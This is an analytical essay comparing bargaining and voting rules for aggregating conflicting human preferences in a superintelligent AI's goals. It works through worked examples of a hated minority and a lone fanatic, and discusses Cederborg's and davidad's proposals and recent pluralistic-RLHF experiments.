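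A better reason to take real power into account is that an agreement will last only if powerful people accept it. Kosoy wanted an agreement that is not worth starting a war or an AI race to improve on, and a government that could win such a race will compare what it is offered with what it could take. But this argument requires using the real consequences of failing to agree as the disagreement point. Those consequences are very unequal and may include whatever harm the parties could threaten one another with. A government would then start bargaining from what its army and laboratories could gain for it, while a prisoner whose guards already torture him would start from continued torture.

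## One person against many under each rule

Kosoy suspected that Nash's rule would fail a person whom millions of people want to hurt, and that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would treat that person better. She gave no numbers, but a simple calculation supports her on both points. Repeating the calculation with a fanatic in the victim's place shows that the protection also has a drawback.

### A person hated by a million others

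Suppose a million people hate one person. As in Kosoy's proposal, failure to agree means everyone dies. Everyone rates that at 0 and a good life at 1. The AI can leave the hated person alone or make their life worse, down to the point where it is barely better than death. Each hater gets an extra payoff of *h* = 0.00001 if the AI goes that far, and proportionally less if it stops short. The numbers are illustrative. The hatred is mild, because to see the person's life made that bad, a hater would accept at most about a 1 in 100,000 risk that everyone dies.

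Let *s* be the share of a good life that the hated person keeps and *N* the number of haters. Each hater then gets 1 + *h*(1 − *s*), and Nash's rule maximises

(1 + *h*(1 − *s*))ᴺ × *s*.

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

1/*s* = *Nh* / (1 + *h*(1 − *s*)), so *s* = (1 + *h*) / (*h*(*N* + 1)).

With these numbers, *s* is almost exactly 0.1. The hated person loses 90% of what made their life better than death, and each hater gains 0.000009. A payoff of 0.1 could mean a life only slightly better than death, or a lottery with a 10% chance of being left alone and a 90% chance of a life barely worth living, and Nash's rule treats the two as equivalent.

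The figure comes from Nash's rule, which weights each person by one over their gain. Each hater's gain is about 1, so the million haters' combined pull is *Nh* = 10. The hated person's opposing pull is 1/*s*, which reaches 10 only when *s* has fallen to 0.1.

Under Nash's rule, the person is unharmed if *Nh* is 1 or less. For example, a million people who each value the punishment at a millionth of a good life do no damage. Above that threshold, ten times as many haters, or ten times as much hatred in each, cuts what the person keeps to a tenth. Sympathisers offset haters, and if 900,000 other people would each lose as much from the person's suffering as a hater gains from it, the person is again unharmed.

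Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is 1 + *h* for a hater and 1 for the hated person. This requires

*s* = (1 + *h*(1 − *s*)) / (1 + *h*), so *s* = (1 + *h*) / (1 + 2*h*).

The hated person keeps about 99.999% of a good life. The formula does not include *N*, so a billion people who hate them would do no more damage than one.

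The egalitarian rule requires equal gains, *s* = 1 + *h*(1 − *s*), which holds only when *s* = 1. So the hated person keeps everything, if a good life is worth the same utility whoever lives it.

Maximising a plain sum of utilities takes away the person's whole good life, because this subtracts 1 from the total and adds *Nh* = 10. The sum starts to favour the haters at the same threshold as Nash's rule, but the person loses everything as soon as that threshold is passed. If the AI could also inflict fates worse than death, and the haters' satisfaction kept rising at the same rate, the sum would favour those fates too. The three bargaining rules would give the same answers as before, because they never leave anyone below the disagreement point.

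Kosoy thought that enormous differences in the most that different people could get might undermine the protection that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule offers. In this example, the person would still keep two thirds of a good life if the haters valued the punishment as much as their own survival (*h* = 1), and more than half however large *h* became. Under Nash's rule, the person would keep about two millionths when *h* = 1 and close to one millionth for larger values.

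### A lone fanatic

In the hundred-person case, one fanatic wants something terrible for 99 ordinary people, and everyone rates extinction, the disagreement point, at 0. The results would be different if the fanatic preferred extinction to Plenty. When R is greater than 1, all three bargaining rules choose a mixture of Plenty and Concession and give Hell no probability, so only the conceded share *t* remains to be settled. An ordinary person gets 1 − *t* and the fanatic gets *t*/2.

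Nash's rule maximises (1 − *t*)⁹⁹ × *t*/2. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 99/(1 − *t*) = 1/*t*, so *t* = 1/100.

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the aspiration payoffs are 1 for an ordinary person, from Plenty, and 0.5 for the fanatic, from Concession. Hell is excluded because it leaves 99 people below the disagreement point. Giving everyone the same fraction of their aspiration payoff requires 1 − *t* = *t*, so *t* = 1/2, and the ordinary people give up half of what makes their lives worth having to satisfy one person in a hundred.

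Equal gains require 1 − *t* = *t*/2, so the egalitarian rule sets *t* at 2/3 and everyone gets 1/3. This result depends on the units. If the designers multiplied the fanatic's numbers by ten, the conceded share *t* would fall to 1/6, and if they halved them, it would rise to 4/5.

Under a plain sum, the fanatic gets no concession, because Plenty totals 99 and Concession totals 0.5. This result also depends on the units. If the designers multiplied the fanatic's numbers by more than 198, full Concession would have the highest total, and if they multiplied them by more than 198 × R, Hell would.

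The table compares the two tests and two other rules, majority voting and the sum of utilities after each person's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Share of a good life that the hated person keeps | Share that 99 ordinary people concede to one fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10% | 1% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 99.999% | 50% |
| Egalitarian | 100% | 67% |
| Plain sum | 0% | 0% |
| Majority rule | 0% | 0% |
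| Sum after rescaling to 0–1 | 0% | 0% if R is below 197, 100% if above |

None of these rules does well in both columns. Only Nash's rule both gives the hated person something and keeps the fanatic's share small, but the hated person gets just 10% of a good life, which few people would call adequate protection.

If nothing like Concession exists, the fanatic's share is a chance of Hell. When R is 99, that chance is 1 in 10,000 under Nash's rule, 1 in 200 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and 1 in 101 under the egalitarian rule. Each ordinary person's expected payoff under the egalitarian rule is then about 0.01, so the risk of Hell cancels almost everything they would gain from being alive.

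### Counting heads and counting camps

Under Nash's rule, influence grows with numbers. If *k* of the hundred people shared the fanatic's values, the conceded share would be *k*/100. Heitzig and Simmons study this property in voting in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. They measure a group's power by the probability of winning that it can guarantee to an option of its choice. In their "Nash Lottery", people rate the options and a computer finds the lottery with the largest product of expected ratings, or equivalently the largest sum of their logarithms. They prove that only the logarithm distributes power in proportion to numbers.

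To see why, suppose that several factions each like only their own option. Faction *i* makes up a share *Sᵢ* of the voters, and its option wins with probability *pᵢ*. Maximising the sum of *Sᵢ f*(*pᵢ*) makes *Sᵢ f′*(*pᵢ*) equal for all factions. This gives every faction a probability equal to its share, however many factions there are, only if *f′*(*p*) is proportional to 1/*p*, which makes *f* a logarithm.

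Heitzig and Simmons show that if everyone likes some compromise almost as much as their own favourite, the Nash Lottery chooses it for certain, even though the rule gives factions proportional power and can otherwise draw lots between their favourites. This could help the hated person. Suppose the AI could banish them to a comfortable place far away, which would leave them 95% of a good life and give the haters 90% of the satisfaction they would get from ruining it. The Nash Lottery would then choose banishment for certain. Haters who would be nearly satisfied by the person's absence are therefore much less dangerous under this rule than those who insist on the suffering itself.

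Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule ignores how many people are in a camp. The 99 ordinary people have identical payoffs, so any agreement gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could hope for, and the rule compares that fraction with the fanatic's. The result would be the same with 99 million ordinary people. Treutlein objected to this feature, but it is the hated person's only protection under the rule, because a million people who hate them count no more than one would.

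Both rules give everyone some minimum above the disagreement point. Under Nash's rule with *n* people, each person gets at least 1/*n* of their largest possible gain. Let *x* be the Nash agreement and *y* any other feasible agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point *d*. A small step from *x* towards *y* cannot raise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's gains, which implies that the ratios (*yᵢ − dᵢ*)/(*xᵢ − dᵢ*) add up to at most *n*. No ratio is negative, so none exceeds *n*, even when *y* is the best such agreement for person *i*.

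Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule guarantees everyone at least 1/*m* of their hopes, where *m* is the number of camps with different payoffs. A lottery that gives each camp its favourite acceptable agreement with probability 1/*m* already achieves this, and the rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. In problems where the rule breaks down, Imai's repaired version keeps the same minimum. With two camps, everyone gets at least half, which is why the hated person never loses more than half of a good life and why the fanatic gets half of Concession.

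No scale-invariant rule that treats people alike can protect every lone victim while refusing every lone fanatic. Suppose 99 people hate one victim so much that their own lives are worth nothing to them while the victim lives well. If the AI leaves the victim alone, the victim gets 1 and the haters get 0. If it reduces the victim's life to the level of death, the victim gets 0 and the haters get 1. In the hundred-person case with the lone fanatic, Concession gives the fanatic 0.5 and the others 0, and Plenty gives the fanatic 0 and the others 1. Doubling the fanatic's units turns this problem into the victim's, so a scale-invariant rule must choose the same way in both. Nash's rule gives the lone person 1% of the most they could get in each case, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives them 50%.

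The hated person does much better than the fanatic in the table because each hater loses only a hundred-thousandth of a good life by sparing them, whereas an ordinary person loses everything under full Concession. A rule can take account of this difference in payoffs, but not of the fact that the hated person is asking to be left alone while the fanatic is asking for power over people's lives.

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, ordinary people also lose more when fanatics want different things. Suppose that ten of the hundred people are fanatics, and that each wants a different concession, worth nothing to anyone else. There are then eleven camps, so the 90 ordinary people keep only 1/11 of Plenty, about 9%. If the ten fanatics all wanted the same thing, the ordinary people would keep 50%. Under Nash's rule, they keep 90% either way. A population of billions could contain a very large number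 of peculiar and incompatible demands, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give each one as much weight as the shared hopes of everyone else.

Kosoy saw a similar danger in including everyone on Earth. She wrote that some people might be so insane that the set of worthwhile agreements would collapse, and that either rule might require filtering out such outliers. Another commenter thought that a population this large would almost certainly include such people, but saw no principled way to decide whom to exclude. A designer who chooses Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule to protect the hated person would need a filter much more urgently than one who chooses Nash's.

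There is a little evidence about which of the two rules people find fairer. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that Nash's rule tends to react more strongly when one side has a bargaining advantage, and cites experiments by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred something closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. That comparison concerns two parties, so it provides little evidence about a million people against one, where the rules differ most.

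### Majority rule

Majority rule doesn't protect the hated person, because a million people can outvote them. The fanatic also loses the vote, but only because the ordinary people happen to be the majority. If 51 of the hundred people were fanatics who exempted one another, they could vote for Hell for the other 49.

Cederborg makes this point about a broad class of voting rules in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. A rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion if it chooses the option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote, whenever such an option exists. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think that, other things being equal, it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option wins every one-on-one vote, so an AI that follows any such rule has to carry it out. The result is the same under Scott Garrabrant's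 version of the criterion, which lets people vote on lotteries over outcomes, because the winning lottery gives the majority its favourite outcome with certainty.

Each person has one vote in each comparison, so it doesn't matter here how weakly the majority wants something or how strongly the minority objects. Even Nash's bargaining rule would not push the minority below its floor, and it would give them 49% of the influence above it.

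Democracies usually avoid such results under majority rule, which Cederborg attributes to the risks of oppression in ordinary politics. A government that persecutes 49% of the population risks resistance and perhaps civil war, so a majority that barely cares will not try it. Constitutions and courts also limit what a majority can do. An AI powerful enough to carry out the majority's wish without risk removes this reason for restraint. One way to restore some restraint is to let people negotiate as though chance would decide whose vote counts. This leads to the random-dictator point, which has its own problem with fanatics.

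Heitzig and Simmons argue that majority power is hard to avoid with any method that uses chance only to break ties. Even a faction with 49% of the votes may be unable to influence any decision. Asking for ratings instead of votes does not help much if people vote strategically. Under range voting, which adds up everyone's ratings from 0 to 100, a majority can always win by giving its favourite 100 and everything else 0.

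Kosoy also opposes giving more power to majorities. She asks whether most people, if they found gay sex disgusting and wanted it not to happen anywhere, should be able to prevent it. She would accept people far away doing things she disapproves of in return for control over her own life.

### Sums on rescaled utilities

A plain sum requires a common unit of utility, and designers may have no good way to find one. One possible solution is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. This gives everyone the same range, which looks like a kind of equality.

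In the hundred-person case, an ordinary person's worst outcome is Hell, at −R, and their best is Plenty, at 1. After rescaling, Plenty scores 1, Hell scores 0 and Concession scores R/(1 + R). The fanatic's numbers already run from 0 to 1. The totals are

- 99 for Plenty,
- 99R/(1 + R) + 0.5 for Concession, and
- 1 for Hell.

Moving from Plenty to Concession lowers the score of each of the 99 ordinary people by 1/(1 + R) on the new scale and raises the fanatic's by 0.5. Concession therefore has the higher total when 99/(1 + R) is less than 0.5, or when R is greater than 197. If R rises from 196 to 198, the ordinary people go from keeping everything to losing everything that makes their lives better than death.

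The ordinary people lose because they have more to fear. When R is large, Hell takes up most of their scale, so the difference between a very good life and no life shrinks to a fraction of a point. The availability of Hell gives the fanatic power, even though nobody proposes it and it would score far below the other outcomes if anyone did. The rat experiment had a similar effect on the anti-utopia point.

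The threshold depends on the proportion of fanatics, not the size of the population. If 1% of people are fanatics who all want the same Concession, the threshold is 197 whether the group has a hundred people or a billion. A single fanatic among a billion people would need R to be about two billion. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much worse than death an outcome can be for a person, which a designer would have to know before trusting the rule.

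This kind of rescaling does not help the hated person. If extinction is the worst outcome on the list, the punishment is worth *h*/(1 + *h*) to each hater on the new scale, the million haters again gain about 10 in total, and the hated person loses 1.

Cederborg raises a more drastic objection to sums that equalise the variance of each person's utilities, the kind in Treutlein's counterexample. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he imagines a man called Bob who gives one option the highest possible utility and every other option the lowest, and claims that Bob would outvote billions of ordinary people.

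If there are *K* options, Bob's utility is 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/*K* and its variance is (1/*K*)(1 − 1/*K*). Rescaling to a standard deviation of 1 means dividing by the current standard deviation, about 1/√*K*, which raises Bob's utility for his preferred option from 1 to about √*K*.

An ordinary person might consider half of the options close to the best and half close to the worst. Their standard deviation is half of their range, so after rescaling their range is only 2. If *N* such people all consider Bob's option the worst possible and agree on a better one, Bob still wins when √*K* is greater than 2*N*. He needs about 39,000 options to win against 99 people, and about 2.6 × 10²⁰ to win against eight billion.

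Cederborg argues that an AI would face far more options than that, because one of its decisions is which successor AI to build. One small family of successors would give each person's delegate some number of votes between 0 and 10²⁰. Varying the votes of just two people's delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs. Ordinary people would find a great many of these designs nearly ideal and a great many nearly as bad as possible, so their utilities would stay spread out while Bob's peak grew. Cederborg says two related normalisation methods have the same problem. The problem is worse for them because they use average absolute differences instead of squared ones, so Bob's peak grows in proportion to *K* itself.

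One reply is that nobody is quite like Bob. To outvote eight billion people, he would have to reject all but about one option in 2.6 × 10²⁰, and even a very stubborn person would accept some variation in details they cannot perceive. But less extreme versions of Bob still have too much influence. Someone who would accept only one option in 10,000 gets a peak of about 100 and counts for as much as 50 ordinary people. A person who insists on one exact religious order for the whole world, and finds every other order equally intolerable, might well accept that small a share of the options.

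The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the options, which is probably a flaw in a rule for settling the fate of humanity. If they described the future in a thousand broad options, Bob could outvote only 15 ordinary people. Dividing the same futures more finely would increase his influence even though nobody's wishes had changed.

Nash's rule limits Bob much more, because it does not compare his scale with anyone else's. If his option is the worst possible for everyone else in a group of *n* people, his chance of getting it is only 1/(*n*(1 + R)), the same as the fanatic's chance of getting Hell when there is no Concession. Dividing the options more finely does not change this chance.

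### Language models and conflicting preferences

Researchers already use some of these rules on a small scale to train or steer language models for people who disagree. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model for everyone mixes their preferences, and its effects resemble those of a plain sum. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a model trained this way matched the judgments of the group it served best 56.2% of the time, but those of two minority groups only 40.3% and 41.2%.

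MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the egalitarian idea instead. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then improves the language model for whichever group currently gets the lowest reward. In theory, a group's size should not matter. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small model, to continue film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted short, positive ones.

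Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's average score fell from 0.673 to 0.590 as its share of the data fell from 20% to 1%. A model trained on the groups' true preferences, rather than estimates of them, scored 0.808. The maximin rule ignores group size, but a small group still does worse because a reward model trained on few examples estimates its preferences poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced this loss by using everyone's data to learn what the groups had in common and each group's own data to learn only how it differed. With this method, the minority scored 0.725 at a 20% share and 0.687 at 1%.

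The results on school mathematics problems were less consistent. The majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones. The new method did better for the minority when its share was 10% or less (0.288 against 0.137 at 5%, for example), but slightly worse at 15% and 20%. Both experiments represented the groups' preferences with formulas, and neither group wanted anything bad to happen to the other. The experiments do show that a rule's formal guarantee to one person against many gives little protection if the AI estimates that person's values poorly.

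*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses both Nash's product and maximin to write a statement for a group that disagrees on a political issue. A language model given one participant's opinion stands in for that participant. The probability it gives each next token (a word or part of a word) is used to measure how well the token suits them. A program can then search possible statements for one that scores well under the chosen rule.

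For Nash's rule, the program finds the lottery over complete statements with the largest product of the participants' expected payoffs. This lottery has a stability property called the core. A subgroup that controlled its proportional share of the probability, say 30% for three people out of ten, could not use that share to make one of its members better off than under this lottery without making another member worse off. The minimum of 1/*n* under Nash's rule is this property applied to a subgroup of one.

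Blair and Larson tested this on a toy problem with 81 possible statements and simulated participants, whose opinions they made more and more extreme. At every level of polarisation, no subgroup could use its own share to do better than it did under the Nash lottery. When the program instead chose the statement with the largest total payoff, some subgroups could do much better once opinions were polarised.

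The single-statement experiments maximised the payoff of the least satisfied participant. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three political questions and measured how surprising the finished statement was to the model standing in for that participant, so lower scores are better. The best search method averaged 2.87 and a second averaged 4.18, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts. Two versions of the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts statements and lets simulated participants vote on them, averaged 9.67 and 15.69, although the 15.69 comes from a different underlying model.

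The comparison favours the search methods, since they optimised the same measure that Blair and Larson used to score the results. It is also uncertain how well the measure reflects real opinions. In a test with 42 people's views on abortion, its correlation with their own ratings of statements was somewhat low, even when the model was given everything they had written. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions. Maximin would also serve a fanatic in the group, because it moves the statement towards whoever is least satisfied, whatever their reason.

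Many systems have no explicit rule and leave a language model to judge what suits everyone. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models grade travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They then reworded the plans without changing their content, for instance by discussing the travellers in a different order. For medium and good plans with eight travellers, rewording produced 2.6 times as much variance in the grades as repeating the same request. When they asked one model how much weight it gave each traveller, the stated weights also changed with the wording. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the weights before the model sees any plan. The same advice would apply to an AI weighing one person against a million, where a small drift in the weights could decide the outcome.

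Designers can also maximise total welfare while keeping each person's harm within a chosen bound. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to find the model behaviour that does this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's measurable features. Maximin is the special case with the tightest achievable bound. They illustrate such rules with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

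A limit of this kind could protect the hated person without a large concession to the fanatic, but only if the designers measure harm from a suitable baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a random choice between the two available answers as the baseline, which seems reasonable for chatbot answers. If the choice were between Plenty and Hell, the baseline would be a coin toss. The fanatic would expect 0.5 from the toss but get 0 from Plenty, so Plenty would count as harming the fanatic. Under maximin, a coin toss would then decide the outcome, giving 99 people a 50% chance of Hell.

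## When failure to agree means extinction or no change

So far, the fanatic in the hundred-person case has rated everyone's death at 0, the same as Plenty. A fanatic who would rather everyone died than see their enemies thrive rates extinction above Plenty. If the bargaining rule treats extinction as the result of failing to agree, this rating can matter more than the choice between Nash's rule and its rivals.

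### Everyone dies

Using extinction as the disagreement point rules out any outcome that someone likes less than everyone dying. It also means that every party faces the same event if talks fail, so a party's starting position doesn't depend on whether it is a government with an army or a prisoner being tortured.

The drawback appears when someone doesn't much mind extinction. Let *e* be the fanatic's rating of extinction, on the scale where Plenty is 0 and Hell is 1. If *e* is 0.4, the fanatic is indifferent between everyone dying and a lottery with a 40% chance of Hell and a 60% chance of Plenty. They will reject any agreement worth less than 0.4 to them. A mixture of Plenty and Concession is worth *t*/2 to them, so the conceded share *t* has to be at least 80%.

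Nash's rule now maximises (1 − *t*)⁹⁹ × (*t*/2 − *e*). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

99/(1 − *t*) = 1/(*t* − 2*e*), so *t* = 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)/100.

For *e* = 0.4 this is 80.2%. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, an ordinary person can gain at most 0.2 and the fanatic at most 0.1. Each gets half of that maximum when *t* is 90%.

| Fanatic's rating of extinction | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
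|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 40.6% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | 90% | 93.3% |
| 0.49 | 98.0% | 99% | 99.3% |
| Above 0.5 | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |

Under Nash's rule, the fanatic first gets 2*e* to meet their floor, then one hundredth of what remains, in proportion to their numbers. With a billion ordinary people, the second part would be almost zero, but the first would still be 80%. Treating the floor only as a constraint, as Ray and Vohra describe, would lower the fanatic's share from 80.2% to 80%.

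If *e* is above 0.5, the fanatic prefers extinction even to full Concession. Adding a chance of Hell would satisfy them but push the others below their own floor. Extinction is then the only outcome that meets both floors, so 99 people who could have lived very well die because of one person's ranking.

Agreement is even easier to block when Concession is unavailable. The fanatic then demands that the chance of Hell be at least *e*, while ordinary people accept at most 1/(1 + R). When R is 99, that limit is 0.01, so no agreement is possible if the fanatic rates extinction above 0.01.

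When failure to agree means extinction, a bargain can also leave people who already have good lives worse off than they are now. At a conceded share of 80.2%, an ordinary person is left with about 0.2. If their present life is worth 0.3 on the same scale, they lose a third of it and have good reason to oppose the project.

### No superintelligence

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, would start from a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he argues that any world-changing use of AI should come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. His reasons are practical as well as ethical, because engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals. He looks for the Nash solution relative to a random dictator.

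Cederborg objected that a random dictator might ask the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. Dalrymple replied that his dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements on the world without superintelligence. Hurting heretics is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves them worse off. The version of CEV that Cederborg criticises in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* does not restrict the dictator in this way.

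Let *sᵢ* be person *i*'s payoff if nobody builds a superintelligence. The AI first discards every outcome that gives anyone less than their *sᵢ*. Each person then names their favourite among the remaining outcomes. The disagreement point for Nash's rule is a lottery that gives each of these favourites the same chance. Every favourite gives person *i* at least *sᵢ*, so the lottery does too, and so does the final agreement.

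Suppose that life without superintelligence is worth 0.3 to each ordinary person and 0.1 to the fanatic, who takes some satisfaction in other people's present hardships. Neither side would accept less, so the conceded share must be between 20% and 70%. The 99 ordinary people would choose 20% and the fanatic would choose 70%, so the average of all 100 choices is 20.5%. No other agreement is better for both sides, so Nash's rule leaves this one unchanged. Compared with today, an ordinary person gets far more, at 0.795, and the fanatic gets slightly more.

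But the higher floor leaves less room for agreement. With ordinary people at 0.3, the fanatic can block everything by rating the present world above 0.35, whereas a fanatic who started from extinction had to rate extinction above 0.5. If ordinary people lived at 0.7, a rating of the present world above 0.15 would be enough.

If failure to agree leaves life as it is, the bargain also preserves existing injustices. Releasing a tortured prisoner is not a Pareto improvement if his jailer enjoys torturing him, unless someone compensates the jailer. And the designers have to predict how the world would go without superintelligence, including its wars and diseases. If "no superintelligence" means only that this project fails, the prediction may well be extinction, as Kosoy expected.

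### Two people who can block every improvement

Cederborg's main objection to Dalrymple's proposal is that there may be no Pareto improvements for the dictator to choose from. Gregg and Jeff are both deeply committed to hurting heretics, but they follow different religions, and everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. A plan that improves anyone's life, including Gregg's or Jeff's, makes the world worse by the values of whichever man considers that person a heretic. A plan that makes someone's life worse is not a Pareto improvement either, because that person objects.

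The argument works with almost any baseline. Cederborg imagines one that nobody would propose, in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as it can. Even with that baseline, Gregg and Jeff would veto relief for anyone.

Both men have to be extreme, because if Gregg would tolerate happy heretics in return for more influence over the far future, a deal would be possible. Cederborg thinks a less extreme person is enough to defeat Dalrymple's baseline. Bob believes a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave, a heretic, would rather have no superintelligence than be punished. The AI either punishes Dave or doesn't, so one of the two men prefers the baseline.

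Once the AI is making the calculation, a world in which nobody built it is no longer possible, so the parties cannot fall back on that world as they could on extinction. Even if the AI switches itself off immediately, the outcome may fall below Bob's floor, because the AI existed and punished nobody.

One commenter suggested comparing each plan with what would happen if the AI, once built, did nothing. Doing nothing would then always be acceptable. Cederborg replied by describing a second Bob, who does not think an inactive AI is in charge of anything and objects only when it acts without punishing heretics. With him in the population, doing nothing is the only acceptable plan. The commenter found the second Bob less convincing than the first but fully accepted the argument against the original baseline.

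Finite hatred is enough to prevent agreement. In the hundred-person case, a fanatic blocks every agreement by rating the disagreement point above 0.5, the most they can get from an agreement the others would accept. Lotteries help in some cases, since Bob might accept a small chance that the AI punishes Dave, but the agreement then includes a risk of torture.

Economists rarely meet this problem. Cederborg imagines an economist, Erik, who calls a new policy a Pareto improvement even though it would make life better for heretics, whom some people want to burn in hell. Erik would probably say that economic policy is not meant to satisfy such people. He can ignore them because they have no veto, but a negotiation that requires everyone's consent gives each of them one.

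### When hatred has a price

The same commenter had first answered Cederborg with an example about cake. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake. One button makes another cake and can be used up to twenty times. A second button tortures heretics and can be used many times. A heretic's payoff is the cake they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's payoff is their own cake plus the heretics' torture minus the heretics' cake.

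Under the commenter's deal, nobody is tortured, the fanatic gets eleven of the twenty new cakes, and each of the nine heretics gets one. The fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off.

The commenter admitted that this was not especially fair, but Nash's rule produces exactly this deal. If each heretic gets *c* cakes, the fanatic gets 20 − 9*c* and gains 20 − 18*c*. The product *c*⁹ × (20 − 18*c*) is largest when *c* = 1. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the same answer, because a heretic could gain at most 10 and the fanatic at most 20, and the deal gives each of them a tenth of their maximum gain. The egalitarian rule gives the heretics only slightly more, about 1.05 cakes each.

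Stronger hatred shrinks the heretics' share but doesn't rule out a deal. If every cake given to a heretic bothers the fanatic as much as losing *k* of their own cakes, Nash's rule gives each heretic 2/(1 + *k*) cakes. When *k* is 9, each heretic gets a fifth of a cake and the fanatic gets 18.2 cakes. When *k* is 99, each heretic gets a fiftieth of a cake. Everyone gains something as long as *k* is finite and the cakes can be cut finely enough.

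The deal contains no torture because the fanatic would lose more from buying it than they would gain. A heretic wants one cake in return for each unit of torture. Giving a heretic a cake is as bad for the fanatic as losing two cakes, since the fanatic misses out on the cake and also dislikes seeing a heretic have it. If the fanatic valued a unit of torture at more than two cakes, efficient deals would include some torture. At five cakes, Nash's rule would give all twenty cakes to the heretics, about 2.2 each, and each heretic would undergo about 0.6 units of torture. By their own values, the heretics would be better off than before.

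Cederborg replied that Bob doesn't add up good and bad acts this way. A murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards, and Bob likewise considers an AI that lets heretics go unpunished unethical, however much cake it makes. The commenter suggested that the AI could make the cakes and then take itself apart, or create weaker AIs that couldn't punish anyone. Bob would still object, because in both cases an AI that neglected its duty would have decided the world's fate.

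The commenter also pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. This is good evidence that most people who hate others would still make a deal with them, at least when neither side is deciding the other's fate. But a Pareto improvement needs everyone's consent, so one person among billions who refuses every deal is enough to prevent it. Reflection might change the minds of some people who would refuse, but it would have to change all of them.

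### Removing outliers

One response is to exclude the people who make agreement impossible, which Kosoy suggested might be necessary. This would exclude some people who wish nobody any harm. Antinatalists think it wrong to bring new people into existence, and some of them might, on reflection, prefer a world without people. A strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, cannot rate any world above extinction, because even a world without suffering would only equal it. This person would gain nothing from any acceptable agreement, so the Nash product would be zero for all of them.

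One commenter in the discussion with Kosoy expected unusual moral views to be especially varied among highly intelligent people, because arriving at them takes some thought. If so, a filter would remove careful thinkers as well as confused ones. Kosoy was willing to override negative utilitarians who would truly stick to their view, but she doubted there were many.

People who worry about extreme suffering are a harder case. They may want humanity to flourish and still refuse a future that carries a small risk of mass torture. Suppose that Concession is unavailable and that R is 99 for every ordinary person except one, an altruist who also cares about the other victims and has an R of 999. The fanatic rates extinction at 0.005 and so demands at least a 0.5% chance of Hell. The other ordinary people would accept up to 1%, but the altruist would accept only 0.1%, so they can't all agree.

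Removing either the fanatic or the altruist solves the problem. Everyone agrees on Plenty if the fanatic is removed, and Nash's rule gives a 0.505% chance of Hell if the altruist is. A rule that removes as few people as possible doesn't settle which of them to remove, and a rule that excludes people who are too willing to let talks fail might remove both.

Designers could instead remove from the bargaining anyone who rejects what nearly everybody else accepts. But that would also remove the person hated by a million others, because that person rejects a punishment the million want. Bargaining was meant to give such a person the power to refuse.

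Excluding people with hateful motives would not remove everyone who blocks agreement. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt used the stones of a ruined temple to build a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef thinks anyone able to rebuild the older temple from those stones has a duty to do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Neither wants to hurt anybody, and most people would gladly grant either wish. If each would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects what he sees as its duty, together they block every plan, because the same stones can't rebuild both temples.

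A cutoff based on people's ratings of extinction would be more precise, but the designers would have to set it very low. If they removed everyone who rated extinction above 0.5 in the hundred-person case, a fanatic who rated it 0.49 could stay and would obtain a conceded share of 98% under Nash's rule. To keep the share at 10% or less, they would have to exclude anyone whose rating was above about 0.045. Cederborg predicted this pattern, in which people who are barely possible to bribe dominate the agreement once those who can't be bribed at all have gone.

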